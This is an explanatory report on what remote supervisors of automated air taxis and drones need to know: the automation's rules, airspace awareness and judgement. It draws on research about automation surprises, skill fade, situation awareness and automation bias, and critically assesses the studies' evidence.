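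The supervisor has to know which states the automation can be in, such as holding or landing, what moves it from one state to another, and which commands it accepts or ignores in each. The supervisor must also know what the aircraft does after losing its link, at which charge levels its behaviour changes, and what happens if nobody gives a command. Supervisors can easily neglect the last of these, because giving no command feels like leaving things as they are. For example, an aircraft in a hold may go back to its route after five minutes whether or not anyone is ready.

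### Low battery during a lost link

An invented battery-powered air taxi follows the rules below. If several rows apply at once, the aircraft follows the highest one.

| State | Trigger | What the aircraft does without a command | Commands it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to land | Less than one minute from touchdown | Lands | None |
| Low battery | Charge falls to 30% | Flies to the nearest open pad | Land now, if the link works |
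| Lost link | No signal for 30 seconds | Continues to its destination | None |
| Holding | Supervisor commands a hold | Circles for five minutes, then resumes its route | Any |
| En route | None of the above | Flies the approved route | Any |

Suppose aircraft A loses its link when it is 12 minutes from its destination, Eastgate, and has 46% charge. For simplicity, assume it uses two percentage points of charge a minute, including during the landing. Its final reserve is 15%. Where will it land?

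A lands at Millfield ten minutes after losing the link, with 26% charge. For the first eight minutes it continues towards its destination, Eastgate, as the rule for a lost link requires. Its charge then reaches 30%, and the low-battery rule takes over and sends it to the nearest open pad, which is Millfield, two minutes away. A supervisor who has memorised every rule but not their order would wrongly predict Eastgate, because A has enough charge to arrive there with 22%.

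The same supervisor is responsible for aircraft B, which has a working link and is due at Millfield at the same time as A. Each site has only one pad, so the supervisor is right to divert B to Eastgate, 12 minutes away, and to tell the controller that A will turn off towards Millfield in eight minutes.

Now suppose a software update lowers the low-battery threshold from 30% to 20% and changes nothing else. In the same situation, A never reaches the threshold, so it flies on to Eastgate and arrives after 12 minutes with 22% battery. B needs no command, but a supervisor who remembers the old rule still diverts it to Eastgate. Both aircraft arrive there together while Millfield is empty, and the controller has cleared traffic from the wrong airspace.

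A supervisor who notices that A has flown past the turn-off can still redirect B. If nobody notices, one aircraft has to wait for the pad. Nobody can tell A to wait, and it has only seven percentage points above its final reserve, enough for three and a half minutes of flying.

Knowing the correct threshold isn't always enough either. The aircraft's list of open pads stops updating when the link drops, so under the old rules A would still head for Millfield if that pad had closed three minutes after the link dropped. The supervisor couldn't change A's course, but could ask the staff at Millfield to clear the pad.

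### Automation surprises

Airline pilots have long had similar trouble with much more complex rules. An automation surprise occurs when the crew expects the automation to do one thing and it does another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected examples involving the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which flies a programmed route through the autopilot and autothrottle.

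Of the 887 pilots at one airline who were sent a questionnaire, 135 replied. Among them, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a story to tell were probably more likely to reply, so their accounts are more useful than the percentages.

In one case, a controller told the pilots to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots had worked out why and started the descent, the aircraft went down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its planned path. The computer had followed its rules, but the pilots had not realised that the old cruise altitude would stop the descent.

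Another crew was on final approach when a controller asked them to fly level and turn left 90 degrees. The approach mode would not disengage. The pilots tried two other modes, but neither engaged, so they switched off all the automation. This resembles the "committed to land" state in the example, except that a supervisor has no equivalent of switching everything off.

Pilots also submitted 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. For instance, the system might leave the selected climb or descent mode to protect the airspeed, which could change the vertical speed dramatically. These reports are relevant to supervisors because someone who never selects a detailed flight mode can still be surprised when the aircraft changes state.

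In another 54 reports, the system rejected what pilots typed. The airline was using three slightly different software versions at once, and the same entry did not work in all of them. Some of these failures contributed to altitude violations. The pilots saw an "Invalid Entry" message, but a supervisor may see no sign of a changed battery threshold until the aircraft fails to turn.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews in training for the 737-300. The pilots quickly learned recipes for standard tasks, but even in the last sessions many had gaps in their understanding of how the system worked as a whole. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off but struggle to apply that knowledge to an aborted one. Sarter and Woods use the term inert knowledge for facts that a pilot has but cannot use when the situation calls for them. In the Eastgate example, a supervisor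 who could recite the whole table but still expected A to continue to its destination would have inert knowledge.

In a later experiment by Sarter and Woods, 20 experienced pilots flew a simulated flight built around the problems from the survey and the training sessions. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but they had latent difficulties that could affect their performance in abnormal situations when time was short.

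The 737-300 is an old design, and its displays made some of these problems worse. But *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* also reports the same kinds of difficulty outside the cockpit, among physicians using computer systems in critical care. That makes them more likely to occur in a control room too, although nobody in these studies was supervising an aircraft from the ground.

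### Ten cognitive skills

If supervisors need this knowledge, their employers need to know how long it lasts. The closest evidence comes from *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), an FAA-funded study by the aerospace company Honeywell. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues first asked experienced A320 and 737 pilots to talk through their work, then used their accounts to list ten cognitive skills that pilots use to manage a flight path. The right-hand column of the table adapts each skill to a supervisor.

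| Skill | What it means for a pilot | What a supervisor would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Seeking information from systems, people and memory | Finding whatever the display does not already show |
| Assessment | Working out how much a piece of information matters | Ranking alerts from several aircraft |
| Integration | Putting pieces of information together | Combining charge, wind and link status |
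| Interpretation | Drawing conclusions from sights and sounds | Reading displays, without the feel or sound of the aircraft |
| Estimation | Calculating a value without measuring it | Checking roughly whether the energy will last |
| Prediction | Projecting events from incomplete information | Working out the next change of state |
| Comparison | Checking pieces of information against each other and noticing change | Comparing the actual flight with the approved plan |
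| Planning | Choosing a strategy and a set of actions | Preparing the next command |
| Communication | Knowing when and how to share information | Telling controllers and colleagues what an aircraft will do |
| Mental construction | Building a mental picture of the situation | Keeping a separate picture for each aircraft |

A supervisor still uses all ten, because none of them consists of moving the controls. The inventory also breaks flight path management into 16 tasks, such as checking the fuel plan or comparing the aircraft's position with its intended one. Only the last task, deciding how to adjust the flight path and energy controls, changes fundamentally for a supervisor, who chooses a command instead.

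The inventory is a reasonable starting point but has gaps. Lubold and colleagues based it on normal operations in aircraft with two pilots. It omits the skill of deciding which of three aircraft to look at next, which the pilots who helped write it had never needed.

### Which knowledge faded

Lubold and colleagues then tested six of the skills: collection, integration, estimation, prediction, planning and communication. They recruited 24 airline pilots in three groups of eight. One group was still flying, another had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier, and the third 12 to 24 months earlier. Half of each group flew an A320 simulator and the other half flew a 737 simulator, with a qualified copilot beside them.

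The experiment covered one flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles in seven scenarios. The pilots reviewed the flight plan, set up the cockpit, took off, handled a request to climb faster, entered a hold, descended under a speed restriction, and landed. After each scenario, an experimenter asked them to explain their thinking. Three coders sorted the answers and the video recordings by skill and type of knowledge, and agreed 88.8% of the time.

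Knowledge of the flight management and autoflight systems appeared the most fragile. Three of the eight pilots who had been away longest took off without switching on the flight director. One noticed within seconds, but the other two took 10 to 15 seconds to identify the problem and then could not remember where the switch was. One pilot who was confused about the automation's modes disconnected it and flew by hand. Returning pilots often knew what information they wanted but not which computer page it was on.

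They remembered other things better, including how aircraft perform in general, how flight controls and engines work, and the standard profile for each phase of flight. They still knew the terrain around Phoenix and the usual flow of traffic at Los Angeles.

One plausible explanation is that facts about automation are more arbitrary. A pilot who has forgotten how a headwind affects range can work it out again, but can't use physics to work out where a designer put a switch. A 30% battery threshold is similarly arbitrary, since the developer could just as easily have chosen 25%. If this explanation is right, a supervisor's contingency rules are among the knowledge that fades fastest. The 747 pilots Casner and colleagues tested still remembered how to tune old radio beacons, but a beacon receiver has far fewer modes to confuse.

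Collection, integration and estimation skills seemed to suffer more than prediction, planning and communication. This partly contradicted the researchers' expectation that collection and integration might be automatic enough to last. The result seems encouraging for supervisors, who rely heavily on prediction, although an intact skill can still fail when the person doesn't remember a necessary fact. In the climb scenario, one pilot knew that slowing down would make the aircraft climb faster but could not remember how slow was safe, and so turned the request down. A supervisor who reasons well but misremembers a battery threshold could also make the wrong decision.

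Eleven pilots, all from the two groups that had stopped flying, repeated the flight about five months later. Three chose the wrong flap setting but caught it before take-off, and two struggled to recall rules of thumb for fuel and weight they had remembered the first time. Four declined a climb request similar to one they had previously accepted, saying they did not want to do the arithmetic.

Five others accepted the request, and Lubold and colleagues judged that three of them miscalculated the climb rate. The researchers describe the request as a climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet in three minutes, which requires 2,000 feet a minute, but they calculate it as 1,666. If they marked the pilots against that figure, some of the three may have been correct.

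The main comparison also has serious limits. The researchers calculated that they needed 32 pilots for their statistical tests but had 24, and they treated the statistics as secondary to their reading of the interviews. The 737 pilots who had been away longest took significantly longer to set up the cockpit and give the briefing than those still flying, but the A320 pilots showed no significant difference. The pilots still flying were also younger and less experienced, averaging about 53 years old and 15,500 flight hours, compared with about 65 and 23,900 for those away longest. Age may therefore have slowed recall in the group away longest, though their extra experience may have helped preserve it.

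None of the pilots who were still flying returned for the second test, so the changes over five months mix forgetting with practice at the experiment itself. The study is best read as a well-informed guess about which knowledge fades first. It still gives an employer a reason to check knowledge of the automation before knowledge of wind or local terrain.

The details about cockpit pages and switches hardly matter for supervisors, because their displays will be different. The time scale applies to them only if time away is counted separately for each situation, such as a low battery during a lost link.

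### The hold that half the pilots got wrong

One of the clearest findings had no obvious connection with time away. During the cruise, a controller told the pilots to hold at a point on their route. The flight computer filled in a direction for the holding pattern that differed from the published one, so the pilots had to correct it and check the length of each leg and the direction of the turns.

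Twelve of the 24 pilots entered the hold incorrectly: three of the eight still flying, six of the eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months, and three of the eight who had been away longest. The higher number in the middle group could easily be due to chance. Most of the A320 errors involved the direction of the pattern, and four pilots across the two aircraft types entered the wrong leg length. One 737 pilot who was still flying set left turns instead of right.

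All of them appeared to check the hold by looking at its picture on the navigation display. Some asked the copilot whether it looked right. Three discovered their mistake only when the experimenter asked how they had verified the hold. Mismatches of this sort led Lubold and colleagues to recommend training in self-assessment. The three said that on a real flight they would expect the copilot to catch the error.

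A supervisor's automation will enter and fly the holding pattern, so the programming errors mostly disappear, but the supervisor can still fail to check the hold properly. The computer offered a plausible default, and half of these experienced pilots accepted all or part of it, or introduced an error of their own, without properly comparing the hold with the chart. A supervisor approving a hold proposed by the automation faces much the same task, possibly without a copilot. The supervisor can see from the display that the aircraft will circle, but must already know the correct location and duration to check them.

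The same scenario also tested planning separately from checking. The controller told the pilots to expect a 55-minute wait, which would have put the fuel they needed to reach another airport at risk. None of the pilots, including those who had entered the hold incorrectly, planned to hold for that long. At the retest, four of the six returning pilots who had made an error the first time entered the hold correctly. They may simply have remembered the mistake, which would suggest that a single memorable mistake can teach something.

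### Would a simpler interface make this knowledge unnecessary?

A designer could argue that these problems are specific to cockpits and that a supervisor should have much less to learn. A typical airliner may have about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted by AeroSafety World (2008). The researchers found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. A supervisor has perhaps half a dozen commands, each named after its result, and can't select the wrong vertical mode because the panel has none.

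Sarter and Woods's survey allows a rough test of this argument, because its reports can be sorted by whether a simpler panel would have prevented them. It would probably have prevented 73 (54 about rejected entries, 10 about having too many ways to do one task, and 9 about values that did not carry over between pages). It would have done little about another 75 (38 on how the system calculates and follows a descent, 28 on uncommanded mode changes, 6 on the approach mode, and 3 on partial failures). Several smaller categories could go either way, and someone else might sort the reports differently, but a simpler panel seems to solve about half of the problem.

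It solves half the problem, which is how to tell the automation what to do. The other half is predicting what the automation will do afterwards, and a simple command can hide more of that. In the invented aircraft, pressing the single "Hold" button makes the aircraft circle for five minutes and then carry on.

A better display could show that A will turn towards Millfield in eight minutes, so the supervisor wouldn't have to work this out from the rules. While the link works, the aircraft can send this prediction, calculated with the software version it is running. After the link drops, the ground software has to calculate it from the last known charge and its own copy of the rules. If nobody has updated that copy, the display will show the old diversion to Millfield, and a supervisor whose knowledge is equally outdated will have no reason to doubt it.

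The amount to learn therefore depends more on the number of conditions that can occur together than on the number of commands. Low battery, lost link and a hold can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Adding a propulsion fault and a loss of satellite navigation raises that to 32. A good priority order makes many of these easy to predict, but some will still surprise people. If the invented aircraft loses its link while holding, the lost-link rule takes priority over the hold, so the aircraft continues to its destination even if it was holding because the pad there was closed.

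## Airspace awareness: knowing what surrounds each aircraft

A supervisor who knows the automation's rules can predict where an aircraft will go. To tell whether going there is a problem, the supervisor also has to know whether the landing pad is open, which other aircraft are heading for it and what the wind conditions are. Researchers study this knowledge as part of situation awareness, which also covers the state of the aircraft itself.

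### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

The human factors researcher Mica Endsley set out the standard definition of situation awareness in 1995. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) summarises its three levels as perceiving the relevant facts (Level 1), understanding what they mean for the task (Level 2), and projecting what will happen next (Level 3).

Suppose it is 15:00 and an air taxi is due to land at Eastgate at 15:14. It cannot land in more than 20 knots of wind. Its alternate is Millfield, and a new restriction will close the airspace on the way there at 15:10.

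- At Level 1, the supervisor sees the notice of the restriction and three wind reports from Eastgate: 12 knots at 14:40, 15 knots at 14:50 and 18 knots at 15:00.
- At Level 2, the supervisor understands that the wind is still within the limit, but that the restriction will soon cut the aircraft off from its alternate.
- At Level 3, the supervisor works out that the wind will be about 22 knots at 15:14 if it keeps rising at the same rate. The aircraft will then be unable to land at Eastgate, and the direct route to Millfield will have closed four minutes earlier.

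If the aircraft needs seven minutes after turning to get through the area, it must turn by 15:03. But the screen may show no alert at 15:00, because the wind is within limits, the pad is open and the restriction has not begun. Software could make the same projection if a designer had connected the wind trend with the restriction. A straight-line projection from three wind reports is a poor forecast, though, so the supervisor may still need to know whether an approaching front or a passing shower is causing the wind to rise.

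Chancey and Politowicz point out that people don't always work through the levels in order. For example, a supervisor who expects the wind to rise will look for the next report, which they might otherwise miss.

### What software can cover

A detect-and-avoid system uses sensors and position broadcasts to find nearby aircraft and steer clear of them. The white paper that Lacher compiled for NASA cites a technical standard for this separation. For aircraft that broadcast their position en route, the minimum is 4,000 feet horizontally, with an added time margin of 35 seconds, or 450 feet vertically. Traffic-management software acts earlier, comparing planned flights so that two aircraft don't need the same space at the same time.

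Both have gaps. Reflections from the ground can hide traffic from some onboard sensors during approach and departure, and the planning software cannot compare plans that private pilots never submitted. Even so, the supervisor's contribution is not to fill these gaps. The table's middle column follows the services that Lacher's working group expected, and the right-hand column is an inference from the supervisor's tasks.

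| Subject | What software can supply | What is left for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Reports and forecasts along the route | Whether a trend will spoil the plan before the aircraft lands |
| Closures | Published notices and restrictions | Closures too recent for the database, and which alternatives they remove |
| Landing sites | Listed status and reserved arrival times | A van on the pad, or a crowd beside it |
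| Controller's instructions | Possibly a transcript | What the controller is trying to achieve, and what will come next |
| Other aircraft in the fleet | Conflicts between submitted plans | Which pads, routes and people a diversion will tie up |

A transcript of a controller's instruction may not be enough for the supervisor. A new heading might be a two-minute detour around another aircraft or the start of a much longer route. The aircraft makes the same turn either way, but only the longer route threatens its energy reserve. The working group thought speech recognition might help with radio calls but doubted it would give the supervisor enough awareness to respond well.

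Airspace awareness is harder still at airfields without a control tower, where pilots announce their positions on a shared frequency and fit themselves into the traffic pattern. Either the software or a person has to work out from those calls where each aircraft is going, and the working group left open which it should be.

By the earlier test of independence, a supervisor who reads the same weather feed as the aircraft adds little to the first level of awareness. Phoning the staff at the landing site helps more, because they can see an obstacle, such as a van, that nobody has entered in the database.

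### Three controllers on three frequencies

Most large uncrewed aircraft currently fly under instrument flight rules, so air traffic controllers keep them apart from other traffic, mainly through spoken instructions. Each controller manages a block of airspace called a sector and normally uses a separate radio frequency. A supervisor with aircraft in three sectors may therefore have to talk to three controllers, two of whom may call at the same time.

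Lacher's working group asked whether one person could keep up with this. A supervisor who misses a call has to ask for a repeat, which delays the reply. An aircraft flying at 120 knots covers two-thirds of a nautical mile in 20 seconds, while controllers generally keep aircraft flying under instrument rules three or five miles apart. If slow replies became common, controllers might leave larger gaps, so fewer aircraft would fit into the same airspace.

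The group also worried that supervisors might confuse aircraft or controllers. Suppose a controller tells Cedar 214 to descend and the supervisor sends the command to Cedar 241. The automation flies the descent as commanded, and the supervisor is now wrong about what both aircraft are doing. The white paper raises these problems as questions and does not measure how often they would occur.

This arrangement does give supervisors a lot of practice. They hear how controllers organise traffic, and they learn of turbulence or runway changes from other pilots' calls. Reducing the radio work would also reduce that practice.

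### Flying with less help from controllers

The working group's main idea was to do without most air traffic control services. In some airspace, pilots flying under visual flight rules can already keep clear of other traffic by looking out of the window. Uncrewed aircraft would keep clear using sensors, shared flight plans and automation, and controllers would not be responsible for separating them.

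Supervisors would have far fewer calls to answer, but would lose the controller as an independent check on traffic. Responsibility for separation would pass to the operator. Supervisors would need at least as much awareness as before, and would get less practice talking to controllers, which they might still have to do in an emergency.

The group considered setting aside lightly used airspace near airports, with controllers approving the areas in advance and an automated system authorising each flight. Controllers could stop new authorisations or withdraw existing ones from aircraft that had not yet entered. The supervisor would therefore have to know each area's status as well as its boundaries. If a controller withdrew permission for an area ahead of all three aircraft, the supervisor would have to reconsider three plans at once.

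For busy airports and emergencies, the group suggested returning to one person per aircraft. That person could concentrate on a single flight and a single controller, which is good practice at building a detailed picture. If an operator always gave the demanding flights to the same few people, the rest would not get this practice. Someone else would also have to take over the other aircraft and quickly build a picture of them.

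The white paper describes one alternative that keeps air traffic control and gives each supervisor all of the company's aircraft in one sector. The supervisor has one controller, one frequency and one area to follow, and passes each aircraft to a colleague as it crosses into the next sector. For awareness alone, this looks like the best arrangement.

Assigning supervisors by sector has practical drawbacks, though. The operator needs a supervisor for every sector its aircraft might enter, and controllers split and combine sectors as traffic changes. A controller might also send an aircraft into a sector where the operator has nobody on duty. And since the same voice answers for every aircraft in a sector, the controller could be the one who mixes them up.

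Supervisors frequently hand aircraft over to one another, so they must also pass on what they know about each aircraft's surroundings. Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* reports discussions that NASA held in 2022 with 13 pilots, controllers and a dispatcher. For planned handovers, the participants wanted the incoming supervisor to watch over a colleague's shoulder before taking over. In an emergency, they generally preferred to keep the aircraft with the problem and hand over the others, because a normal flight is quicker to explain.

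Researchers at NASA's Langley centre drew the opposite conclusion for their own multi-aircraft flights. They planned to hand over the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person could concentrate on it, according to the m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025). That gives the aircraft more attention, but from someone who has only just learned what is wrong with it. Neither document reports a test comparing the two approaches.

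### When software makes the navigation decisions

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how people's awareness changes when software takes over decisions. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes choices from stored expert rules, and then the system failed. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had while using the system.

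Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. Their experiment is closer to a supervisor's work than most pilot research because it automated navigation decisions rather than control movements. It suggests that supervisors who compare two landing sites before seeing the software's choice will understand the situation better than those who only approve the choice. But the experiment did not involve several aircraft, and a supervisor whose software fails may have no way to take over its work.

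The experiment measured a momentary loss of awareness, not a lasting loss of the skill needed to build it. Endsley's slides for her company, SA Technologies, also list the two separately. If a supervisor takes much longer to regain awareness than a year ago, or regains it with more gaps, the skill has probably faded.

### Six people and up to 96 drones

In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six pilots who already supervise highly automated aircraft for the drone-delivery company Wing. The pilots used Wing's normal interface in a simulation of deliveries around Dallas. They watched the drones, crewed aircraft and weather, and could pause further departures. In real operations they can also order drones to land immediately, but the researchers left this option out of the test.

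Each of the six pilots completed two one-hour trials. In the first, three pilots were responsible for 10 launch sites and three for 24, with an average of about 27 to 31 drones in flight. In the second, all six were responsible for 24 launch sites, with an average of 76 drones in flight and a peak of 96. The pilots answered a question about the situation three times every ten minutes. They answered 93% correctly in the first trial and 96% in the second, and their measured workload did not rise significantly.

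These scores are weak evidence of awareness, because a pilot who had largely stopped following the situation could have scored well. For the question about which aircraft was the most erratic, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display if no crewed aircraft was causing a conflict. The other two questions were whether the pilot expected to change the system's status and whether the pilot expected its operability to change, and the correct answer was almost always no.

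The weather change near the end of each trial was a better test. In Adams and colleagues' example from the first trial, the wind rose from 12 to 22 knots. The update changed only the time, wind direction and wind speed in a line of coded text. The pilots knew roughly when to expect an update and should have paused departures when they saw it.

More than two minutes after the weather change, four of the six pilots had not paused. Three still had not when the next question came three and a half minutes later. Pilots therefore gave seven wrong answers to the 12 questions that depended on the weather change, despite an overall score of 93%. Adams and colleagues think the pilots had probably not noticed the new report. If so, the pilots failed at perception, which the experiment did not ask about directly. The scoring could not identify a pilot who had seen the report but decided not to pause.

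Far fewer pilots missed the weather change in the second trial. The pilots had already been through a similar trial that day, and the researchers suggest that they had learned from it. Since the trial with more drones always came second, the experiment cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the number of drones. Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from six people.

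The results also apply only partly to air taxis. A Wing pilot can respond to bad weather by stopping all departures, without knowing much about any particular drone. A supervisor of three air taxis may have to find a different landing place for each one.

The number of launch sites may matter more than the number of aircraft. In the first trial, the three pilots with 24 launch sites interacted with their displays and reference materials 524 times, compared with 277 times for the three with 10 sites, although both groups had similar numbers of drones. With only three pilots in each group, the difference could reflect their individual habits.

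Adams presented the study at a 2025 meeting of the m:N Working Group, where she also said that communication requirements, not the number of aircraft, drove changes in workload and performance. DroneLife (2026) reported this as a research finding from the meeting. The claim is plausible, but the Wing experiment does not support it, because the pilots did not have to talk to launch-site staff and the communications channel on their screen was a mock-up.

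### Interruptions

A radio call about one aircraft interrupts the supervision of the others. Chancey and Politowicz designed an experiment to study this, using two or four simulated air taxis, close to the three that Wisk plans. Participants with piloting or drone experience watch ten-minute recordings while a memory task interrupts them. At unpredictable moments the screen freezes and they have to give each aircraft's position, altitude, speed, heading and next sector. This method is better than the Wing study's because the answers are harder to guess, but the researchers had tested eight of a planned 30 people by October 2024, and the experiment has not yet answered the question.

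They also summarise an earlier experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in which students watched one, two or three videos. Interrupted students scored significantly lower on understanding, but not on perception. Likewise, a supervisor returning from a radio call might still know where each aircraft is but forget why one needed attention.

These experiments also measured awareness at a given moment. No one has yet tested the same supervisors before and after months of work with good automation, so the case for regular practice at this skill rests on more general evidence that mental skills fade.

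### Regions the supervisor has never visited

A remote supervisor can be responsible for aircraft over a city they have never seen. The pilots in Honeywell's study still remembered the terrain around Phoenix after up to two years away from flying. Refresher training depends on such earlier knowledge, so a supervisor new to a region needs initial training on that region, however experienced they are elsewhere.

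Some local features, such as hills, masts and airspace boundaries, are on maps. Supervisors also learn recurring patterns, such as fog that lingers in one valley, a sea breeze that arrives most summer afternoons, or a controller's usual way of routing arrivals around a busy airport. They can learn much of this remotely by predicting events on recorded days and checking what happened. A visit may be more useful for seeing what surrounds a landing site, and airline dispatchers make familiarisation flights for similar reasons. None of the experiments above tested whether a visit improves a supervisor's awareness.

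Local knowledge may also help a supervisor recover from interruptions. Chancey and Politowicz expected people with a more accurate mental model to lose less awareness when interrupted, because they can fill in some of what they missed. If that is right, a supervisor new to a region will need longer to recover after each radio call and should perhaps start with fewer aircraft.

The experts Wolter and Davikoff consulted favoured seating supervisors in regional groups, or pods, so that everyone in a pod would know the local traffic and weather. Wolter and Davikoff also warn that one person may be able to handle fewer aircraft when flights are scattered. Wing pilots' displays were busier when they had more launch sites, which fits this warning, but both pieces of evidence are weak.

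Regional groups would regularly use their local knowledge, but only of one region. The study also assumed separate supervisors for ground, terminal and en-route work, so someone who handled only en-route flights would rarely follow conditions at a landing site. Both arrangements would fall short if a storm closed every pad in a region, because the aircraft would have to go to the next region, where the local supervisors know the landing sites but have not been following these flights. The experts suggested keeping running notes on each flight, so that the new supervisor would at least have somewhere to start.

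## Judgement: deciding whether to intervene

A supervisor who knows an aircraft's rules and surroundings can still let a bad plan run or interrupt a good one. Avoiding both errors takes judgement, which has four steps. The supervisor forms an expectation of how the flight should go, roughly estimates the figures that matter, notices when the display differs from what they expected, and decides whether the difference justifies a command.

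Suppose an air taxi has 30 nautical miles to go at an airspeed of 120 knots. It has 62% charge left, uses two percentage points a minute and has a final reserve of 15%. The display predicts that it will land with 32%. The supervisor knows that the aircraft has just turned into a 20-knot headwind, which cuts its ground speed to 100 knots. At that speed, the rest of the flight will take 18 minutes and use 36 points, leaving 26%. The display's 32% is what the aircraft would have left in still air, so the software has probably left out the wind.

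This mismatch doesn't justify a command, because 26% is well above the final reserve. The supervisor can leave the aircraft alone, find out what happened to the wind data and look again in five minutes. If the aircraft had only 48% left, the display would predict a landing with 18% and the supervisor 12%. The mismatch would still be six points, but the aircraft would use part of its final reserve, so the supervisor should consider a diversion.

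With 62% left, a supervisor who never made the estimate would also have left the aircraft alone. An observer would see no command from either supervisor, although only one made a decision. With 48% left, only the supervisor who made the estimate would know to intervene.

### Why estimate what the software has already calculated?

Katherine Volz and Michael Dorneich of Iowa State University did the closest research on this question, in two studies of flight planning. Volz's thesis, *Cognitive skill degradation: Analysis and evaluation in flight planning* (2018), and their 2020 journal article describe the studies.

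Volz and Dorneich began by interviewing six pilots: two professionals, three instructors and an experienced private pilot. The pilots also planned a flight from Ames, Iowa, to Minneapolis while thinking aloud. They had a chart and an E6-B, a circular slide rule for working out headings, times and fuel. From the interviews, Volz and Dorneich listed 12 cognitive skills, including calculating, estimating and noticing.

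The pilots preferred to estimate the answers themselves and let software do the exact calculations. Software can calculate correctly from a wrong number. The flight to Minneapolis was 174 miles at 115 knots, or about an hour and a half. Someone who typed 147 instead of 174 would get 77 minutes and a fuel figure that was also too low. A pilot with a rough idea of the right answer would notice that a quarter of an hour was missing.

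The pilots said that people learn through experience to notice when a figure "does not look right", and that beginners often miss such errors, especially when busy. They thought it vital to learn the calculations by hand before moving on to software. Volz and Dorneich concluded that calculation may matter mainly because it helps people learn to estimate and notice errors.

A supervisor doesn't need to keep the skill of using a slide rule, because no command depends on it. Estimation is worth keeping, but only where the supervisor has an independent source for at least one of the inputs, such as a separate wind report in the air taxi example.

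The six pilots also predicted that calculation and estimation would fade without practice. Volz and Dorneich later tested this prediction.

### Forty-six students and a slide rule

The second study began with 59 students, none of whom had planned a flight before. They learned to use the slide rule and practised until they got every question right on a practice test. They then returned every two weeks for a total of five trials, and 46 completed all five.

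In each trial, the students answered six questions about headings, speeds, distances and fuel. Only the numbers changed from one trial to the next. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last trials, but in between some used a tablet app that did the calculations. Scores are the proportion of correct answers.

| Group | Students | Method in trials 2, 3 and 4 | Trial 1 | Trial 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
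| Manual | 18 | Slide rule each time | .70 | .50 | −.20 |
| Alternating | 12 | App, slide rule, app | .83 | .47 | −.36 |
| Automation | 16 | App each time | .77 | .37 | −.40 |

All three groups got significantly worse. The automation group lost twice as much as the manual group, the only significant difference between the groups' losses (p = .045). Groups that waited longer between their first and second slide-rule trials also had a larger drop between the two. The wait was two weeks for the manual group, four for the alternating group and eight for the automation group. Solving the same kinds of problem with the app in between did not prevent the loss.

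The automation group also found the work harder when they returned to the slide rule. Their average workload rating rose from 4.4 to 5.7 on a 20-point scale, while the manual group's fell slightly. For a supervisor, the extra effort could matter as much as lower accuracy, because a busy person is likely to skip an estimate that has become hard work. The article's completion times are less useful because its figures for the manual group contradict each other.

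The difference in scores is weaker evidence than it first appears. The manual group started lowest, so its score had the least room to fall. In the last trial it scored .13 higher than the automation group, about 1.4 times the standard error of that difference, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The students were also beginners who had barely learned the task. They had just scored 100% on the practice test, yet they got only 70% to 83% right in the first trial. The manual group's scores fell only between the first and second trials, then stayed about level. This looks more like a newly learned skill settling at its true level than an established one fading. A supervisor who had made thousands of estimates would probably lose the skill more slowly.

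Volz and Dorneich deliberately gave no feedback after the trials, so a student who misread the slide rule could repeat the mistake for eight weeks. This may explain why regular practice kept the manual group's scores steady without improving them. They note that in real flight planning, a pilot would probably discover the error when trying to use the plan.

The biggest limitation for this subject is that the students had to calculate exact answers. Nobody asked them to estimate or showed them a wrong answer to see whether they would notice. Volz and Dorneich suggest that poor estimation may have kept the students from catching their own mistakes, which is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. The FAA-funded experiment with returning airline pilots offers some support, since estimation was among the skills that seemed to suffer most. A better test would show supervisors flight predictions,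 some containing errors, and would be repeated after several months of normal work.

### Thirty pilots and a bad recommendation

A supervisor will often have to judge a proposed plan rather than a single number. The usual worry is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. People with this bias may favour the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it.

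Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how software affects such decisions. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program:

- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, point by point, and the program worked out the fuel and time.
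- In the request version, pilots could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set for turbulence and rain.
- In the automatic version, the program also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, before the pilots had looked for one.

The program wrongly treated weather forecasts as certain. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, this led it to recommend an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A western route was better. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten with the request version and four of the ten with the automatic version.

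This result, which people often cite as evidence of automation bias, rests on small numbers. If the versions had no effect, a difference as large as one in ten against four in ten would still arise by chance about 30% of the time. The evidence that the software influenced the pilots is stronger in another case, where its advice was sound.

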